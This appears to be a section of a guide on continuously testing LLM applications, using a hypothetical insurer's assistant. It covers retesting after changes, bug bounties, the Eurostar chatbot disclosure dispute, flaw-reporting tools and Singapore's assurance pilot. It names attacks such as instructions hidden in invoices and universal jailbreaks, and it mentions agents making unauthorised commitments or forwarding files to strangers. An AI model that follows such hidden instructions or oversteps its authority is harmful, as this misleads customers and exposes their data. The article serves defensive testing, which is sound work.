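The insurer fixes its assistant, tests it again and launches two weeks late. The test results describe the version it launched and become less reliable with every later change. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, calls pre-launch tests a snapshot. It recommends testing again regularly, when user feedback reveals a gap, and after any significant change to the product.

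### Why a test result goes out of date

Some changes come from the supplier, even if the insurer's own engineers haven't touched the assistant for a month. The supplier may replace the model with one that gives better answers on average but more readily follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

The insurer makes changes too. IMDA advises developers to run the full set of tests again whenever they reword the standing instructions. Less obviously, new documents can make the tests themselves outdated. If the insurer starts covering houses left empty for up to 45 days instead of 30, some answers marked correct in its stored tests become wrong, and the assistant could fail a test by describing the new policy accurately.

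A product can also become less safe when nobody changes it, because attackers learn new methods. If somebody publishes a new way to hide instructions in a photograph, the product may be vulnerable to it and still pass every stored test.

| What has changed | Tests to run | Who should run them |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | All stored tests, plus a fresh sample of customers' questions | Engineers run the tests; claims handlers mark the answers |
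| The assistant's instructions or filters | All stored tests, including harmless requests it should still carry out | Engineers, automatically |
| Policy documents | Questions about the changed clauses, after correcting the expected answers | Claims handlers |
| A tool, or what it can reach | All stored tests, plus new attacks on that tool | Internal testers, with an outside firm if the tool can send data or money |
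| Attackers' methods | The new attack and variations on it | Internal testers or a hired specialist |
| A customer reports a fault | The reported case and similar ones, which then join the stored tests | Whoever can judge the fault |

After a significant change, IMDA suggests repeating the original tests. This shows whether the product still behaves as it did before, but it does not test tools added since the tests were written. For routine reviews, IMDA suggests a smaller selection of the original tests.

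The insurer also has to allow for chance when it compares two versions. If 3 of 300 stored attacks worked against the old model and 6 work against the new one, the new model may be no worse, because six or more would succeed about 8% of the time even if the failure rate were still 1%. The engineers would learn much more from running those six attacks another 50 times on each version than from the two totals.

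### Three kinds of "continuous" testing

Companies use "continuous testing" to mean automated tests at every update, regularly scheduled rounds of testing by people, or a reporting channel that is always open. A company that has only one of these can truthfully advertise continuous testing, so a customer should ask which it means.

ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, tests them with an automated feature called Continuous Red Teaming. According to the company's own account, relayed in Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, the feature uses the testing tool Promptfoo to look for more than 50 types of weakness, including instructions hidden in documents and leaks of personal data from one customer's session to another. It also checks whether an agent will make legal or business commitments without authority, which is close to the burst-pipe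 fault. ASAPP records the attack success rate for each model update and uses automated graders, which it says reduce human bias.

ASAPP does not publish any of those rates, so we can't tell how well its agents resist attack. An overall rate could also hide a serious new fault. If testers ran 100 attacks of each of 50 types, an update that let 40 more disguised documents through would raise the overall rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A general test for unauthorised promises wouldn't cover the insurer's rule on empty houses unless somebody had added it.

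Automated tests mostly repeat known attacks. Scheduled campaigns can find new ones because they give skilled people time to explore. Microsoft's yearly campaign, Zero Day Quest, invites up to 45 outside researchers to its headquarters to attack Copilot and other products. Researchers can qualify through a two-month open challenge. According to SecurityWeek, the first event brought in more than 600 reports, and Microsoft offered up to $5 million in rewards for the next.

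If the insurer runs a testing campaign every six months, a fault that appears at a random time will be present for an average of three months before the next campaign. Customers would upload about 50,000 documents in that time.

An open channel has no such gap, but it depends on someone noticing the fault and reporting it. A customer who receives a rude reply will notice immediately. One who receives a false promise of cover may find out only when the insurer refuses the claim. One whose claims file has gone to a dishonest garage may never know, and the garage won't report it.

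### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty gives people a reason to use the open channel. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run bounties that cover AI, but they pay for different things.

Microsoft pays researchers mainly for security flaws. SecurityWeek reports awards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in Copilot products and up to $5,000 for moderate ones. Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which means interfering with the model's replies without altering the model itself. An incomplete report of the same flaw earns a tenth as much, which encourages researchers to write down the steps to reproduce it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, it normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

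Microsoft's total payments are much larger, but they cover far more than AI. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers over the past year. That is an average of about $36,000 each, down from about $49,000 for the 344 researchers paid the year before.

Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by October 2025, when it launched a separate bounty program for those products. SecurityWeek reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still wants to hear about them. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, finds that Google's rules define four kinds of prompt attack and accept three. Perhaps Google pays when an injection does something like leak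 data, but not when it only changes what the chatbot says.

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026, alongside an older program for security flaws. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks that reliably hijack a user's agent, leaks of its confidential information, and ways around account restrictions, among other things. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The top award is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

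Anthropic's safety bounty covers much of what the others leave out. The company is looking for universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the question, but only those that beat its strongest filters, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* puts the maximum reward at $35,000 and notes that researchers must apply or be invited, have relevant experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also accepts reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people have seen on social media, as its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains. In May 2026 the company opened a separate bug bounty to everyone, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

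None of the four would clearly pay for the burst-pipe answer. Microsoft normally excludes such mistakes, Anthropic wants something much more general, and OpenAI considers other problems case by case if they directly harm users and have a specific remedy.

### Why harmful answers are harder to judge

Google says a bounty is the wrong format for problems with the content of a model's answers. Someone who reads another customer's claims file has clearly gained unauthorized access, but whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked, what they already knew and what they were likely to do next.

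Such faults are hard to count, which also becomes expensive when each one earns a reward. Someone could get bad answers from the insurer's assistant about burst pipes, frozen pipes and leaking boilers, then claim three rewards for what might be one problem. People could also produce bad answers in bulk if companies paid for each one.

Companies can avoid most of these arguments by defining the harmful result in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Applications were open for two months. A precise definition makes it much easier to agree on a winner, but success on five questions is weak evidence about other dangers.

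The insurer could copy the idea on a small scale, for example by offering $500 to anyone who, starting from a new chat, gets the assistant to promise cover for a house that has been empty for seven weeks. Claims handlers could judge the entries in minutes, but the offer would only uncover faults the insurer had already thought to name.

### The Eurostar report

Eurostar's live customer chatbot had much the same fault as the insurer's chat window, which let users alter earlier messages. Eurostar's handling of the outside testers' report is at least as instructive.

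CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tested Eurostar's chatbot under the company's published policy, which invited people to report security flaws. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the firm emailed its findings to the address in the policy on 11 June 2025 and wrote again on 18 June, but got no answer. After nearly a month it used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who told it to go through the reporting programme, which it had already done.

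Weeks later, Eurostar had no record of the report because it had changed or outsourced its reporting process. When the testers persisted, Eurostar accused them of blackmail, according to City AM. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives a milder version, in which a security executive suggested that their continued attempts to draw attention to the flaws could be seen as blackmail. Both versions appear to come from the testers' side. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, just over six months after its first email.

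City AM reports that Eurostar eventually fixed the flaws, but Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws* says the company fixed only some of them. Eurostar told City AM that it had promptly dealt with issues from early testing and that the chatbot had no access to other systems.

The blogger mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, the tool ASAPP uses, argues that most of Pen Test Partners' findings weren't vulnerabilities. In mldangelo's view, a vulnerability requires a broken security boundary and demonstrated damage, and Pen Test Partners had shown mostly normal model behaviour, some possible improvements and one minor web bug. Pen Test Partners accepts that it did not try to reach other people's data, but warns that the same weaknesses could become much worse if the chatbot gained more functions.

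The flaws did little harm in a chatbot that could only answer general questions, but the same server fault would matter much more in the insurer's assistant, which can open claims files. Eurostar should still have answered the email, and it could have explained in a paragraph why it considered the findings minor.

Eurostar also told City AM that it had well-established security governance and used outside ethical hackers, but the report still got lost. The insurer could check its own channel with little effort if someone outside the security team sent a harmless test report every few months, especially after a change of contractor, and timed the reply.

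### Sending one report to everyone affected

Reporting a fault gets harder when it affects several companies. A jailbreak that works on one supplier's model may also work on other suppliers' models, and on products that other companies built with those models. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Only 3 of the 12 systems they studied accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and many omitted questions about details engineers need, such as the model's exact version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

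FLARE-AI, the free reporting platform that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to replace all these forms with one. The first questions establish the kind of problem, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. Six answers are required, and a full report has up to 30. The platform produces a file that software can read, suggests which developers, security bodies and public databases should receive it, and lets the person choose among them. It does not accept child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to send, and directs people to the authorities instead.

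Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without FLARE-AI, their tool for reporting AI flaws, a researcher might spend a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organisations. The tool was still a demonstration when they released it on 1 July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly. One route for reports leads to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has long coordinated reports of software flaws. Experts there will review a report and, if it has merit, arrange disclosure with the companies affected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

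This could help the insurer if somebody finds a fault in its supplier's model. It won't help much with a fault in the forwarding tool, which only the insurer can repair. The insurer needs an address on its own website for reports of those faults, and someone to read them.

Reading reports may take longer than it used to, because people now use AI to write them in bulk. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* says the problem led the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared international programme, to pause submissions. If 95 of every 100 reports were worthless and each took 20 minutes to assess, the insurer would spend nearly seven hours for every real fault. A form that asks for the exact steps to reproduce the fault would help, and so would software that tries those steps on a test copy before anyone reads the report.

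### What the supplier has tested and what it hasn't

Scale AI, which sells testing, and *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore AISI, a government-backed institute, both warn against assuming that a model's supplier has already done the testing. An insurer that buys its model might make this assumption.

Suppliers generally test for dangers that many customers share, such as help with weapons or hacking, and for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. The insurer should ask for those results and check that they apply to the version it is buying. It should also ask how much notice it will get before the supplier changes or withdraws that version. With 30 days' notice, it could run all its stored tests and have claims handlers mark a new sample of answers before the switch.

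Only the insurer can test whether the assistant applies its exclusions correctly, keeps customers' records apart and sends files only to approved addresses. Scale AI's staff say they would test an airline's chatbot mainly on discounts, refunds and anything else that could cost the airline money. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave small businesses false legal advice, and city agencies publicly pointed out some of its errors after launch. One of the Scale AI staff suggests that the city could have asked those agencies to try it first. The insurer could ask its claims department to do the same.

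Some faults are both companies' responsibility. The supplier can train its model to ignore instructions hidden in an invoice, and the insurer can restrict where the assistant sends files. The insurer should make its own fix at once, because it can't know when the supplier's fix will arrive or how well it will work. Outside testers may also have to work out which company is responsible for a flaw they find. Microsoft, for example, tells people who find flaws in the OpenAI model behind Copilot to report them to OpenAI.

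Permission to test is divided the same way. The insurer can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but not on the supplier's servers or other customers. Google says its bounty doesn't permit attacks on applications that belong to its cloud customers, though those customers can authorise penetration tests of their own applications. An outside tester who finds the insurer's assistant running on Google's cloud therefore needs the insurer's consent before testing it.

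Automated tests need care because every attack on the assistant also sends a request to the supplier's model. The rules for Zero Day Quest prohibit denial-of-service tests, automated tests that generate excessive traffic, and the use of other people's passwords, even leaked ones. OpenAI requires people who test its agents' connections to third-party tools to respect the third parties' terms. Before sending ten thousand disguised invoices overnight, the insurer should read its contract and get the supplier's written agreement on the volume and kinds of attack. It should also use a separate account, because the supplier might mistake the test for abuse and suspend the account that serves real customers.

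### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers products used in settings including banks, hospitals and an airport. Sixteen of the 17 products were already live, seven of them in beta or with limited groups of users. Only five served people outside the organisation.

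The rules required outsiders to test the whole product, not just its model. Testers used simulations of unusual situations on ten of the 17 products, test sets written for the specific product on nine, and red teaming on seven. They used standard benchmarks on only five, to check for general risks such as offensive content.

Two firms tested Changi Airport's public chatbot. PRISM Eval made thousands of hostile attempts to get unsafe content from it. Guardrails AI invented different kinds of traveller and generated questions they might ask, partly to see whether the chatbot refused requests it should have answered. CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp, was a smaller project. According to IMDA, the testing firm Advai started with public collections of attacks, then wrote 386 of its own, including doctored content and subtle imitations of real scams. The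 public attacks gave Advai a quick first impression, but it needed its own to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. An insurer could manage this workload. The hardest part was finding or creating suitable test data, which caused trouble in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality and security rules caused trouble in five, sometimes by limiting testers' access to the product.

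Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. To have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, even if every prompt is an independent test. In an article for the same report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 300 prompts, the chance is about 3%.

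The pilot shows that outsiders can test a working product in a few weeks. The organisers chose not to see the results, so they can't say how many faults the testers found or whether the products became safer. They wanted to learn how people design tests, and companies may have been more willing to take part on those terms.

### Arrangements for small and large companies

Some of the pilot's participants worried about cost. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complains of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for organisations without AI expertise or big security budgets. His firm sells testing, so he has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to buy.

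A small deployer can still do all three kinds of continuous testing. The table compares our insurer, which has one assistant, with a company that has hundreds of AI products.

| | Insurer with one assistant | Company with hundreds of products |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at every update | Its own stored tests, run with free software such as Promptfoo or IMDA's Moonshot | A permanent team maintains shared tests, and each product team adds its own |
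| Human campaigns | One a year, plus one for each risky new tool; $25,000 to $200,000 for an outside firm, on Forrester's estimate | Internal campaigns all year, with outside specialists for the riskiest products |
| Open channel | A public address and two named employees; no standing bounty | A bounty with staff to assess reports; rewards can run to millions of dollars a year |
| Urgent repairs | An engineer on call who can switch off the forwarding tool | A team on duty day and night |

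Even if the software is free, someone has to investigate the failures. At two hours per update, 40 updates a year would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. The insurer could reduce the cost of its yearly campaign by preparing the test copy, fictitious customers and sample documents before the outside firm arrives, since test data caused the most trouble in Singapore.

A bounty makes less sense for the insurer than for Microsoft. Two employees could not assess hundreds of reports, many of them machine-written, and most of the senders would know nothing about insurance. The insurer can thank people who report real faults, and pay them if it likes, without advertising a reward.

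The engineer on call also needs the authority to act on a report outside office hours. If a researcher reports on a Friday evening that the assistant is sending claims files to strangers, and the engineer must wait until Monday for a manager's approval, customers will upload more than a thousand documents over the weekend. The insurer should let the engineer switch off the forwarding tool immediately and explain the decision afterwards.
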